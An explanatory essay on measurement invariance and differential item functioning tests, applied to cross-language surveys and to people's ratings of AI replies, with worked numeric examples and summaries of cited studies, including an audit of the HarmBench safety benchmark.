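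To test the configural level, researchers fit the model to all groups at once but let each group have its own loadings and intercepts. They check that the model reproduces the observed covariances well and that no loading is very small. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups and see how much worse the model fits. If it fits nearly as well as before, they accept metric invariance and do the same with the intercepts.

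The usual measure of fit is the comparative fit index, or CFI. It compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

$$\text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}}-df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}}-df_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-square) measures the distance between the model and the data, and $df$, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the misfit that chance alone would produce. Suppose the bottom of the fraction is 2,000 and the top is 100 for the configural model, which gives a CFI of .95. Requiring equal loadings might raise the top to 110 and lower the CFI to .945. Then requiring equal intercepts as well might raise the top to 160 and lower the CFI to .92. Researchers usually reject a restriction if it lowers the CFI by more than about .01, so they would accept metric invariance here (a fall of .005) and reject scalar invariance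 (a further fall of .025).

Researchers adopted this rule because the older method, a significance test on the change in chi-square, flags trivial differences when samples are large. But the .01 limit comes from simulations, and a real study may not resemble them. A fall of .012 in the CFI also does not show whether a country's average is off by a twentieth of a point or half a point on the questionnaire, or which item is responsible. Separate methods can find a single item that works differently in one group, a problem called differential item functioning. One alternative to the rule is to estimate how far each loading or intercept would move if it were allowed to differ between groups, and to act only on those that would move by more than a set amount.

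With only three items, the developer also could not test whether the items measure a single concept. Three items have six variances and covariances, and the model uses them to estimate six unknowns (three loadings and three error variances), so it fits perfectly whatever people answer. The developer could still test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across groups, but would need a fourth item, or items for a second construct, to test whether the three items measure the same thing.

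### When exact equality fails

Surveys that cover many countries seldom reach scalar invariance. Meitinger and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the test requires every loading and intercept to be exactly equal across countries, and some differences may be too small to matter. Researchers can relax the requirement in several ways.

Under *partial invariance*, some items may differ between groups as long as at least two per construct have the same loadings and intercepts in every group. In the example, the developer would let the politeness item have its own intercept in B and estimate the means from the other two items. The estimated means would then correctly show no difference between the countries. Some studies have found two items too few, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite a more recent and detailed simulation in which partial invariance was enough under various conditions.

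The developer has to know which two items to trust, but cannot tell from the averages in B (4.9, 4.2 and 4.1). They would be the same if people in B wanted respect 0.9 units more than people in A and the intercepts of the decisions and condescension items were 0.9 points lower in B. In that case, only the politeness item would be trustworthy. Researchers usually prefer the explanation with one odd item to the one with two, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

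*Alignment* automates that preference. The software starts from the configural model and looks for the group means and variances that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and put the differences into as few of them as possible. Roughly speaking, it adds up the square roots of the differences and chooses the smallest total:

| Mean assumed for B | Differences left in the intercepts | Sum of square roots |
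|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 0, −0.9, −0.9 | 1.90 |

The software picks 0, which is correct in this case. A method that minimised the squared differences would pick 0.3 and spread the politeness item's bias across all three items. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, alignment generally works if fewer than about 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ, and it can work with many more. It gives the wrong answer when the simplest explanation is not the true one. For example, if two of the three items were biased in the same direction, alignment would attribute the bias to the third.

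*Bayesian approximate invariance* suits cases where many items differ slightly. Before looking at the data, researchers state how large they expect the differences to be. For instance, they might expect differences centred on zero with a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. The model then pulls the estimates towards equality without forcing them to be equal. This works well when small differences cancel out across items and countries. It would work badly for the politeness item, whose difference of 0.9 is nine standard deviations from zero, because the model would shrink that difference and distort the other estimates to compensate. Researchers also disagree about what variance to choose, and the choice can change how countries rank.

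Both methods treat groups that differ from the majority as exceptions. This is misleading if the countries form clusters, say one in which politeness is central to respect and another in which it is not. *Mixture multigroup factor analysis* sorts countries into classes that share loadings, intercepts or both. A simpler tool tests every pair of countries and draws a map with lines connecting the pairs that pass. Researchers can then compare countries within a cluster but not between clusters. For example, they might be able to compare Mexico with Chile and Japan with Korea, but not Mexico with Japan.

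These methods all show how the groups differ, but not why. According to Meitinger and colleagues, a scale may fail a test because the test is too strict or because of construct, method or item bias. They recommend combining the statistics with other evidence, such as asking participants what they had in mind.

### Does translation make answers less comparable?

Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, used these tests to examine the effect of language. They analysed responses to the old 21-item version of Schwartz's values scale from two rounds of the European Social Survey, each with about 17,000 people. The ten groups were countries or parts of countries that had answered in English, French, German or Dutch. The survey's translators had followed a rigorous procedure, so the study tests good translations.

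Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten values, but even within a single country the researchers could separate only six or seven. Answers about power and achievement, for instance, correlated so closely that the researchers had to treat the two as one value. When they compared all ten groups at once, the same items measured the same values, and at least two items per value had equal loadings. The intercepts were not equal, even for two items per value. On this evidence, researchers could compare how the values relate to other things in these groups, but not how strongly people in each group held them.

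They then compared the groups two at a time, and counted the values that failed to reach partial scalar invariance.

| Values that failed | 30 pairs with different languages | 16 pairs with the same language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22 (73%) | 8 (50%) |
| At least two | 10 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Three or more | 6 (20%) | 0 |

Davidov and De Beuckelaer conclude that translation may seriously distort comparability, even when translators follow a rigorous procedure. The figures support this less firmly than it seems. All four comparisons between English-speaking or Dutch-speaking groups passed for every value, so the eight failures with a shared language must have come from the twelve comparisons between French-speaking or German-speaking groups. Their failure rate of 67 percent is not far below the 73 percent for pairs with different languages. The same few countries also appear repeatedly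 in the pairs, so chance could account for part of the difference between shared-language and different-language pairs.

Countries that share a language usually share other things too. Britain and Ireland, for example, have similar television and institutions. Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that they could not separate language from the rest of culture, but they cite an earlier study of a multinational company's employees that comes closer to doing so. Its measure of working climate reached scalar invariance across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but not in any comparison that involved more than one language. Since those four countries are far apart, this suggests that language itself matters, though employees of one company may be more alike than their compatriots are.

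### A moral questionnaire in 15 languages

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is closer in subject to an AI consultation. It measures agreement with some implications of utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. Five of its nine items concern "impartial beneficence", such as whether people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four concern "instrumental harm", such as whether it is right to harm one innocent person to help several others. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues (2024) compared the English version with 14 translations in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. They aimed for at least 400 people per version and had between 399 and 2,605 for each translation.

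Eight of the translations, including the Chinese, German and Polish ones, failed at the configural level. The Russian version reached only configural invariance. The French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish versions reached metric invariance. No version reached scalar invariance, so nobody can use the ordinary scores to rank countries by how utilitarian their people are.

Translators produced the versions by translation, back-translation and discussion, and tried them out on non-academic readers. A bilingual expert then reviewed each version. Only the Hungarian and Spanish reviewers marked any items as problematic, all for grammatical reasons. Yet the Spanish version, with four marked items, reached metric invariance, while the German and Chinese versions, with none, failed at the first level. Expert review and statistical testing evidently detect different problems, so a consultation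 that uses only one will miss some problems that the other would find.

The failures also differ in seriousness. Oshiro and colleagues estimated how far the unequal loadings and intercepts alone would move a group's total score. For impartial beneficence, where totals run from 5 to 35, the effect was about 0.3 points in French but 5 points in Chinese. The kidney item was among the worst in Chinese. The Greek version failed at the configural level, but it fitted the two-part model better than the English version did and showed only minor signs of trouble. A developer who learned only that the Greek and Chinese versions had both failed would not know that the Greek one was far more usable.

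Oshiro and colleagues suggested several explanations for the misfit in each language, from wording to a real difference in the concept, but their data could not show which were correct. The model did not fit even the English answers especially well. Language was also a crude way of grouping people, since those who answered in Spanish came from Spain and at least seven Latin American countries.

### Scales about AI

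Few researchers have tested measures of people's views on AI in this way. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that developed or checked scales of attitudes towards AI. Only four had participants in more than one country, and the examples Olpak gives compare Britain, the United States, Germany and Poland. Some scales measure one overall attitude, some separate hopes from worries, and some have up to six parts. Olpak warns that two scales labelled "AI attitude" may measure different things.

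Most of the other studies develop or adapt a scale in a single country. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version of one scale for invariance between men and women and between university disciplines, but not between countries. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025) gave a Japanese version of another scale to 3,689 people and removed an item because its loading was low. To compare Japan with Britain on that scale, researchers would have to drop the item in Britain too and then test the remaining items for invariance.

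The scale most directly relevant to consultations measures whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reduced 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires to 13 in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. Eight items measure whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, for example "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure whether its actions reflect this, for example "led me away from what I wanted". A model with these two parts fitted the answers well (CFI = .969), but the researchers tested the scale only on English speakers in the United States and Britain. They call for studies in more cultural groups.

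The questionnaire may cause difficulties elsewhere because all five items about the system's actions are worded negatively, while the eight about understanding are not. People who tend to agree with any statement would score high on understanding and low on actions, whatever they thought of the system. If this tendency is stronger in one country, the relationship between the two parts will differ there even if people's views are the same.

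Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide one of the few real tests across languages. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Treated as one scale, the six items reached metric invariance but not scalar invariance, because forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by .015. Some of the gap between the average answers in China (5.39 out of 7) and Finland (4.79) may therefore come from how individual items work in the two countries.

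Their best-known result does not depend on scalar invariance. In all nine countries, the item about destroying enemy units without human intervention received the least support. This result comes from comparing items within each country, so a Finnish habit of giving lower ratings would not affect it. A consultation that cannot compare countries' averages could still report which option came last in each country.

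Other studies compare countries without testing for invariance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that its German participants were considerably more positive about AI than its Serbian participants, but the researchers caution that they did not assess invariance. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses attitudes to AI in 24 national samples. Its results changed little when the researchers used only the items available in every country, but they note that such checks "do not establish language invariance". An item can appear in every questionnaire and still differ in meaning between languages.

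### Why most consultations cannot run these tests

A typical consultation has one item per value. The average answer to a single item is $\mu=\nu+\lambda\alpha$, where only $\mu$ is known. If people in one country average 5.0 on "The assistant should be respectful" and people in another average 4.5, the difference could come from the intercept $\nu$, the loading $\lambda$ or the wish for respect $\alpha$. A larger sample would measure the averages more precisely but would not show which of these differs.

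Samples are often too small as well. About a third of the roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's study lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Answers on a seven-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which with 37 people per country gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points for the difference between two countries on one item. Even the large fault in the politeness item (0.9 points) would be hard to detect, and a smaller one would go unnoticed. With 400 people per country, the number Oshiro and colleagues aimed for, the margin is about 0.2 points, but 19 countries would need 7,600 participants.

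Some consultations have enough participants to test whether groups share a concept, but their answers have the wrong form. Van Liemt and colleagues had an average of 433 people in each of 13 countries, but for many questions people chose from a list or answered in their own words. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people without giving them any fixed items about values. The six rounds of Global Dialogues in 2025 had over 10,000 participants in seven languages, which might be enough to compare languages if every round repeated the same few items. But when participants write the statements themselves, the items differ between rounds.

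Organisers could run the test for a few important values instead of all of them. Putting five items about respect to 400 people in each of three languages would require 1,200 participants, not many more than OpenAI had. The items would also have to divide opinion, because factor analysis relies on differences between people within a country. If nearly everyone strongly agrees with all five statements, there is too little variation to show much about which statements belong together.

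### What passing a test does not prove

A scale can reach scalar invariance even when one group answers every item in a biased way. In the earlier example, with all loadings equal to 1, raising all three intercepts in country B by 0.3 instead of raising one by 0.9 gives averages in B of 4.3, 4.5 and 4.4. A model with the original intercepts and a mean of 0.3 on the construct predicts exactly these averages, so the test will not detect the bias, and the developer will again conclude that people in B want more respect.

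Translated answer scales can easily shift the answers to every item. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the highest answer was "completely appropriate" in the American version and *jiwei qiadang*, "extremely appropriate", in the mainland Chinese version. If people choose "extremely" more readily than "completely", the Chinese answers to all six items will be higher. This would look like greater support for military AI, and the researchers could not have ruled it out even if the scale had reached scalar invariance.

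A pass can also result from a weak test. With small samples, researchers may miss a real difference. Samples of very unequal size can also hide differences, so Oshiro and colleagues, who had 6,325 people for the English version, repeated their tests on resampled data. They also warn that when the basic model fits poorly, an apparent pass may result from the poor fit.

For a consultation, the most serious limitation is that the test covers only the items in the questionnaire. None of the developer's three statements mentions the greeting that Spanish-speaking participants might expect, or the level of formality that Japanese participants might. The statements could have the same loadings and intercepts in both languages because they cover only what the two concepts have in common.

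## How is a single statement that works differently in one group found?

When a questionnaire fails an invariance test, researchers look for the items responsible by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if people from different groups tend to answer it differently even when they match on the construct being measured. The methods come from educational testing, where researchers check whether equally able students from different groups are equally likely to answer a question correctly.

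Suppose the developer in the invented case shows 30 AI replies to 200 people in each of two language groups, A and B, and asks whether each reply is harmful. Each reply is an item, and the construct is strictness, meaning how readily a person calls AI replies harmful. One reply advises a user to tell their parents bluntly that they are wrong about money. In group A, 40 percent of people call this reply harmful, compared with 60 percent in group B.

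### Why a gap between averages is not enough

The same gap can arise in two different ways. The table divides people into those who call few of the other replies harmful (lenient) and those who call many harmful (strict).

| Who calls the reply harmful | Case 1: group A | Case 1: group B | Case 2: group A | Case 2: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient people | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 45 of 150 | 15 of 50 |
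| Strict people | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 105 of 150 |
| **Everyone** | **80 of 200** | **120 of 200** | **80 of 200** | **120 of 200** |

In case 2, 30 percent of the lenient people and 70 percent of the strict people call the reply harmful, whichever group they belong to. Group B objects more often only because it has more strict people. Researchers call this difference "impact", and the developer learns nothing specific about this reply from it. In case 1, the only case of DIF, the groups are equally strict overall, but people in B object to this reply more than equally strict people in A do.

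Raw gaps don't reliably indicate DIF in real data either. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* analyses a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one question, male students led by 7.6 percentage points, but the difference became negligible once Briggs matched students on total score. On another, female students led by only 3.1 points, but the question showed moderate DIF.

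In case 1, people in B object more at both levels of strictness. This is uniform DIF, and it corresponds to a different intercept in a factor model. With non-uniform DIF, the gap varies with strictness and may even change direction. For example, if 20 lenient people in A and 40 in B call the reply harmful, as before, but 80 strict people in A and only 60 in B do, both groups average 50 percent and the reply looks unproblematic. Yet in B, people's opinion of it is much less related to how strict they are about other replies. Like a low loading in a factor model, this is a sign that they may be judging it on different grounds.

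### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The oldest of the common methods needs little more than counting. Researchers match people on their total score, usually grouped into bands, and compare the groups within each band. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, give the formula that combines the bands into one figure, the common odds ratio:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{\sum_j y_{Aj}\,n_{Bj}/T_j}{\sum_j n_{Aj}\,y_{Bj}/T_j}$$

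Here $y$ and $n$ are the numbers of people in a group who answer yes and no in band $j$, and $T$ is everyone in that band. For case 1,

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{20\times60/200+60\times20/200}{80\times40/200+40\times80/200}=\frac{6+6}{16+16}=0.375$$

Among equally strict people, the odds of calling the reply harmful are 0.375 times as high in A as in B. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale called delta, on which 0 means no DIF:

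$$\Delta=-2.35\ln(0.375)\approx2.3$$

The positive sign means that people in B say yes more readily. ETS sorts items into three classes by the size of delta and by whether chance could explain it. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules:

| Class | DIF | Rule (ignoring the sign of delta) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Medium | Everything between A and C |
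| C | Large | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

With 400 people, the standard error of delta in the example is about 0.54, so the delta of 2.3 is significantly greater than 1 and the reply falls in class C. With 100 people and the same percentages, the standard error would double and the reply would drop to class B.

The method fails badly with non-uniform DIF. In the example where the gap reverses, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 22, so the ratio is 1 and the method detects no DIF. If the bands are wide, the "strict" people in B may be stricter than the "strict" people in A. The matching is then incomplete, and the remaining difference in strictness will look like DIF.

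### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can use each person's exact score instead of a band, and it can detect a gap that reverses. Researchers predict the log odds of a yes from the person's score on the other replies ($s$), the group ($g$, which is 0 for A and 1 for B) and the product of the two:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\beta_0+\beta_1s+\beta_2g+\beta_3sg$$

Analysts start with the score alone, then add the group term ($\beta_2$), then the product of score and group ($\beta_3$), and test whether each addition improves the predictions. The item has uniform DIF if the group term improves them, and non-uniform DIF if the product does.

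Setting $s$ to 0 for lenient people and 1 for strict people in case 1 gives $\beta_2=0.98$ and $\beta_3=0$. Here $\beta_2$ is the Mantel-Haenszel result in another form, since $-\ln(0.375)=0.98$. When the gap reverses, $\beta_2$ is still 0.98 but $\beta_3$ is −1.96. Lenient people in B are then more likely than lenient people in A to call the reply harmful, while strict people in B are less likely than strict people in A to do so, by the same amount in log-odds.

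The method assumes that the log odds rise in a straight line with the score, so it can report DIF when the relationship is only curved. It also doesn't check the score itself, so a score that measures poorly still produces poor matches between respondents. With rating scales instead of yes-or-no answers, a group's general preference for the ends of the scale can also make the method report DIF falsely.

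### Comparing item response curves

The third approach estimates strictness instead of counting yeses. Item response models describe each item by a curve that gives the probability of a yes at every level of the construct:

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

- $\theta$ (theta) is the person's strictness, estimated from all their answers.
- $b$ is the level of strictness at which half of people call the reply harmful.
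- $a$ is how steeply the probability rises around that level.

Researchers fit the model twice, once with a single curve for the reply and once with a separate curve for each group, and test whether the separate curves fit significantly better. A difference in $b$ shifts the curve sideways, which is called uniform DIF, while a difference in $a$ changes its slope, which is called non-uniform DIF. When $a$ is the same for every item, the sideways distance between the curves equals the Mantel-Haenszel log odds ratio, so in case 1 the curve for B lies 0.98 units to the left.

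Strictness has no natural zero, so fitting each group separately can mislead researchers. Suppose people in B are half a unit stricter than people in A, and researchers set each group's average to zero. As Briggs explains, the real difference between the groups then shows up in the items, and every reply seems to work differently. To prevent this, researchers need some items they can assume work alike in both groups. The curves also take more data to estimate than a table of counts, and they are misleading if the items measure more than one construct.

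### A survey about AI in two languages

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) used item response curves to compare the Russian and English versions of a survey. A dating platform had asked 2,617 users about AI agents that would chat with matches on their behalf. The two versions worked alike on all four questions about sending out one's own agent but differed on two of the three about dealing with someone else's.

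One of these was about how people would feel if their agent chatted with another agent to find common interests before they joined in. Among equally receptive people, those who answered in English chose "strange and frightening" more often. After the researchers adjusted for this, the English speakers scored as more receptive to other people's agents, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two effects had nearly cancelled out, so the original analysis showed almost no difference between the languages.

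Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that norms about authenticity and politeness might explain the result, but they acknowledge that the rejecting answers may simply sound harsher in one language. Only 232 people used the English version, and they chose it themselves. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), which documents the data, advises other researchers either to fit a separate curve for each language on the two questions or to compare the languages only on the remaining ones. Either way, comparing how people feel about receiving messages from agents depends almost entirely on one question, about group chats with agents. If that question also works differently between the languages, the English speakers' greater receptivity may not be real.

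### What to do with a flagged item

The statistics cannot show why an item has DIF or whether the DIF is a fault. In Zieky's example, women taking a licensing test for nurses might find a question about breast cancer easier than equally knowledgeable men. The question is fair in that test because every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. At ETS, people who did not work on the test, including some from outside the organization, review class C questions. If they think a question might be unfair, ETS removes it before reporting scores.

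Zumbo writes in a history of these methods that researchers long put more effort into flagging items than into explaining why they were flagged. Some flags are also due to chance alone. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of the Mantel-Haenszel method, concludes that when a test flags only about 5 percent of items, a sizeable share of those flags could be false alarms. In a set of 30 replies, 5 percent would be one or two flags.

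For translated items there are some known causes to look for. Earlier research on aptitude tests, cited in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), traced DIF to changes in linguistic difficulty, item format and cultural familiarity. Bilingual reviewers of the reply about parents might find any of the following:

- *The translation is harsher than the original.* The reply in B's language may use a verb form that no one would use to a parent. The developer should correct the translation and ask new participants.
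- *The wording depends on local knowledge.* Perhaps the reply mentions a kind of pension that exists only in A's country, and people in B cannot tell how serious the quarrel is. The developer could explain it or use a different example.
- *The reply means the same thing, but people in B regard disrespect to parents as harm.* The developer should keep it and report the groups' answers separately.
- *Nobody can find a reason.* The developer could leave the reply out of comparisons of total scores and test it again in the next round.

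Dropping an item is a reasonable default in an examination, where the aim is to rank students and another question can replace it. In a consultation, however, if the developer drops every reply that people in B judge differently for reasons of their own, the remaining replies will make people seem to agree about harm more than they do.

### When the matching is at fault

All three methods are circular because they match people by their answers to other items in the same questionnaire. Like invariance tests, they therefore miss a bias that affects every item equally, which Briggs calls the fundamental problem. If the word used for "harmful" in B's language is milder than the English word, people there may apply it more readily to all 30 replies, and the analysis will match them with people in A who really are stricter. The developer would need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such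 as a separate check of what the word covers.

A shift in some of the items can be even more misleading. In a set of ten replies, people in B might call six harmful more readily than equally strict people in A, by one unit of log odds, while the other four work alike in both groups. If researchers line up the groups by their average over all ten replies, they count the average shift of 0.6 as a difference in strictness. The six faulty replies then appear only 0.4 too high, and the four sound ones appear 0.6 too low. These are absolute deltas of about 0.9 and 1.4 on the ETS scale. With a large enough sample, researchers would put the faulty replies in class A and flag the sound ones as class B.

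The usual remedy is *purification*, in which researchers run the analysis once, remove the flagged items from the matching score, and run it again. ETS does this in two steps, while other researchers repeat it until two runs flag the same items. Henninger and colleagues firmly recommend purification, and report that repeating it helps most when many items have DIF. But it would not work for the ten replies, because the first run would remove the wrong ones. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that the methods implicitly assume a reasonably large set of sound items.

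The alternative is to choose *anchor items*, which researchers assume work the same way in every group, and to judge all the others against them. Some methods choose the anchors automatically, such as by taking the four items with the least sign of DIF in a first run. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) instead shift one group's items relative to the other's until most of them line up and only a few stand apart. They find the best position with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. At that position, a few items account for nearly all the DIF. The idea is close to alignment, described in the previous section. For the ten replies, this method would line up the six faulty ones and flag the four sound ones.

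Strobl and colleagues acknowledge that with real data no one can check whether the anchors were the right ones. They recommend looking at the other positions where a group of items lines up, because two clusters may mean that the items measure two things. In the example, a developer who saw a cluster of six and a cluster of four could read the replies and ask what the items in each cluster have in common. Perhaps the six are all about family. Knowing this would be more useful than knowing which cluster the software treated as normal.

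### The same items under different scores

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the AI safety benchmark HarmBench, shows how much a DIF verdict depends on the matching score. HarmBench is a set of prompts that try to get language models to do something harmful. The audit treated 81 models as test-takers and 398 prompts as items. Two LLM judges (language models that score another model's output against a written criterion) rated every response, and a model passed an item only if both gave it perfect marks. The DIF analysis grouped the models by developer, with 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

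Stewart and colleagues first matched models on a single estimate of how well they refuse harmful requests. They then used narrower estimates for three types of prompt (direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text), and finally for seven subjects such as cybercrime and harassment.

| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
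|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Three scores, by type of prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Seven scores, by subject | 2 | 5 |

Models can be poorly matched on an overall score because it mixes different abilities. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends partly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with whether it refuses to explain a cyberattack. Two models with the same total may be good at different things, and if these strengths differ by developer, individual prompts will show DIF. Zieky describes the same effect in a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Students with the same total are matched mainly on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF.

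A larger study suggests that matching models on a general "safety" score would work even less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found three separate factors, including truthfulness and strictness in refusing. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

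Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that the developers' models are alike. The narrower scores come from the same items they are used to test, so they can hide a real difference between developers. The groups were also small, and models from one developer are not independent of each other. A second comparison in the audit again shows that a gap in averages is different from DIF. Models available only through a company's service averaged 0.776 and openly downloadable ones 0.507, but neither method flagged any item.

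The developer in the invented case faces the same choice of score. If 25 of the 30 replies concern violence and five concern rudeness, an overall score matches people mainly on how they judge violence. Suppose people in B are as strict as people in A about violence but stricter about rudeness. All five replies about rudeness may then show DIF. If the developer scores rudeness separately, those replies no longer show DIF, and the groups simply differ in how strictly they judge rudeness. Both descriptions fit the same answers, and neither shows whether rudeness belongs under "harmful", which was the developer's original question.

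### Has anyone tested human ratings of AI output?

No published study appears to have tested for differential item functioning (DIF) in how people from different countries or language groups rate AI output. Researchers have collected such ratings but tend to use them to study other questions. For example, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) relates people's ratings of how harmful conversations with language models are to the cultural zone of their country of birth, their ethnicity, age and gender. An effect of cultural zone in such an analysis is a difference between average ratings, which could arise because one group is stricter in general or because it sees a few conversations differently.

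The nearest evidence concerns hate speech written by people. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that the pattern of answers to questions about hate speech varied with annotators' age and personality. That variation does not directly show how their beliefs about hate speech differ.

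In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared language models with people by having nine models answer ten questions about social media comments that thousands of people had already rated. After allowing for each model's general severity, they found that 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from what the human ratings predicted. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. The comments were largely in English, so translation cannot explain why the models applied the same questions differently from the human raters.

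A first study of AI replies need not be expensive. With 30 replies and 200 people in each of two languages, as in the invented example, researchers would usually detect a difference as large as the one in case 1 but could easily miss a medium one.

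## Does failing an invariance test mean that groups cannot be compared?

Most survey methodologists would say yes, at least for comparisons of averages. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues write in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that such comparisons are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale works the same way in every group. Scales rarely meet this requirement, called scalar invariance, across many countries, so it would rule out most international comparisons of attitudes. The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart argued that the requirement is wrong. They were defending their own index of "emancipative values", but the dispute also affects what a consultation can report when its questionnaire fails the test.

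### The index and its test results

The index comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in about a hundred countries. Welzel designed it to measure how strongly people want authority over their own lives and how far they grant others the same. Its twelve items form four components:

| Component | What the three items cover |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience |
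| Choice | How acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are |
| Equality | Whether men should come before women in education, jobs and political leadership |
| Voice | How much priority to give free speech, a say in government, and a say at work and in the community |

Researchers average the answers for each country and use the averages to explain, for example, why some countries are more democratic than others. Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that the theory behind the index assumes these values mean the same thing in every society, and that societies differ in how strongly they hold them.

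Alemán and Woods tested that assumption with data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the survey's value measures were mostly not comparable, except among a few Western post-industrial countries. But their test was narrower than their conclusion, because they used only eleven of the twelve items and sorted them into two components instead of four. They also covered only four of the ten "cultural zones" into which Welzel divides the world, three of them with just one country each.

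Sokolov tested all ten zones and found that each had at least one item with a loading that was below 0.3, indistinguishable from zero, or negative, so the index failed at the configural level. However, the three items in the choice component reached approximate invariance, by the Bayesian method, across all the countries in the survey. Sokolov recommends comparing countries on choice and not on the whole index.

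### When the failure is arithmetic

In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) explain such failures differently. If nearly everyone in a country answers close to one end of a rating scale, the answers cannot vary much, and the correlations between items shrink. An invariance test may then fail even if people in every country understand the items the same way.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people in each of two countries whether an assistant may joke about politicians, the police and religion. Respondents fall into three types, and each type gives the same answers in both countries.

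| Kind of person | Politicians | Police | Religion | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | No | No | 500 | 900 |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | No | 250 | 90 |
| Relaxed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 | 10 |

Let $p$ be the share who accept jokes about politicians and $q$ the share who accept jokes about religion. Everyone in the second group also belongs to the first, so the correlation between the two answers is

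$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

This gives .58 in country A and .30 in country B. The loadings change too. If the developer sets the loading of the politicians item to 1, the loading of the religion item is the ratio of their covariances with the police item:

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-p)}=\frac{q}{p}$$

The result is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, so metric invariance fails. The questions work identically in both countries, and the results differ only because B has fewer relaxed people. But a developer might wrongly conclude that in B, tolerance of religious jokes has little to do with tolerance of other jokes.

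Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that this argument ignores factor models designed for answers in a few ordered categories. These models give each item a threshold, the level of tolerance at which a person switches from no to yes, rather than assuming that answers rise in a straight line with the construct. In the example, invariance failed because the model was unsuitable. One set of thresholds fits both countries, provided that people in B are less tolerant on average and differ less from each other.

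That is a good answer in principle, but a better model cannot make up for missing data. Only 10 people in B accept jokes about religion, so a sample of 200 would contain about two of them, which is too few to estimate how that item relates to the others.

Real data show a pattern like the one in the example. In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost analysed how people in 30 countries rated eight statements about whether society is fair, on a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Answers varied least in countries such as Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, where most people rejected the statements. When they grouped the countries by how much answers varied, only the group with the most variation (Britain, New Zealand, Denmark, the United States, Italy and Russia) reached an acceptable level of scalar invariance. The arithmetic would produce this result, but three of those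 six countries also share a language, which could also help explain it.

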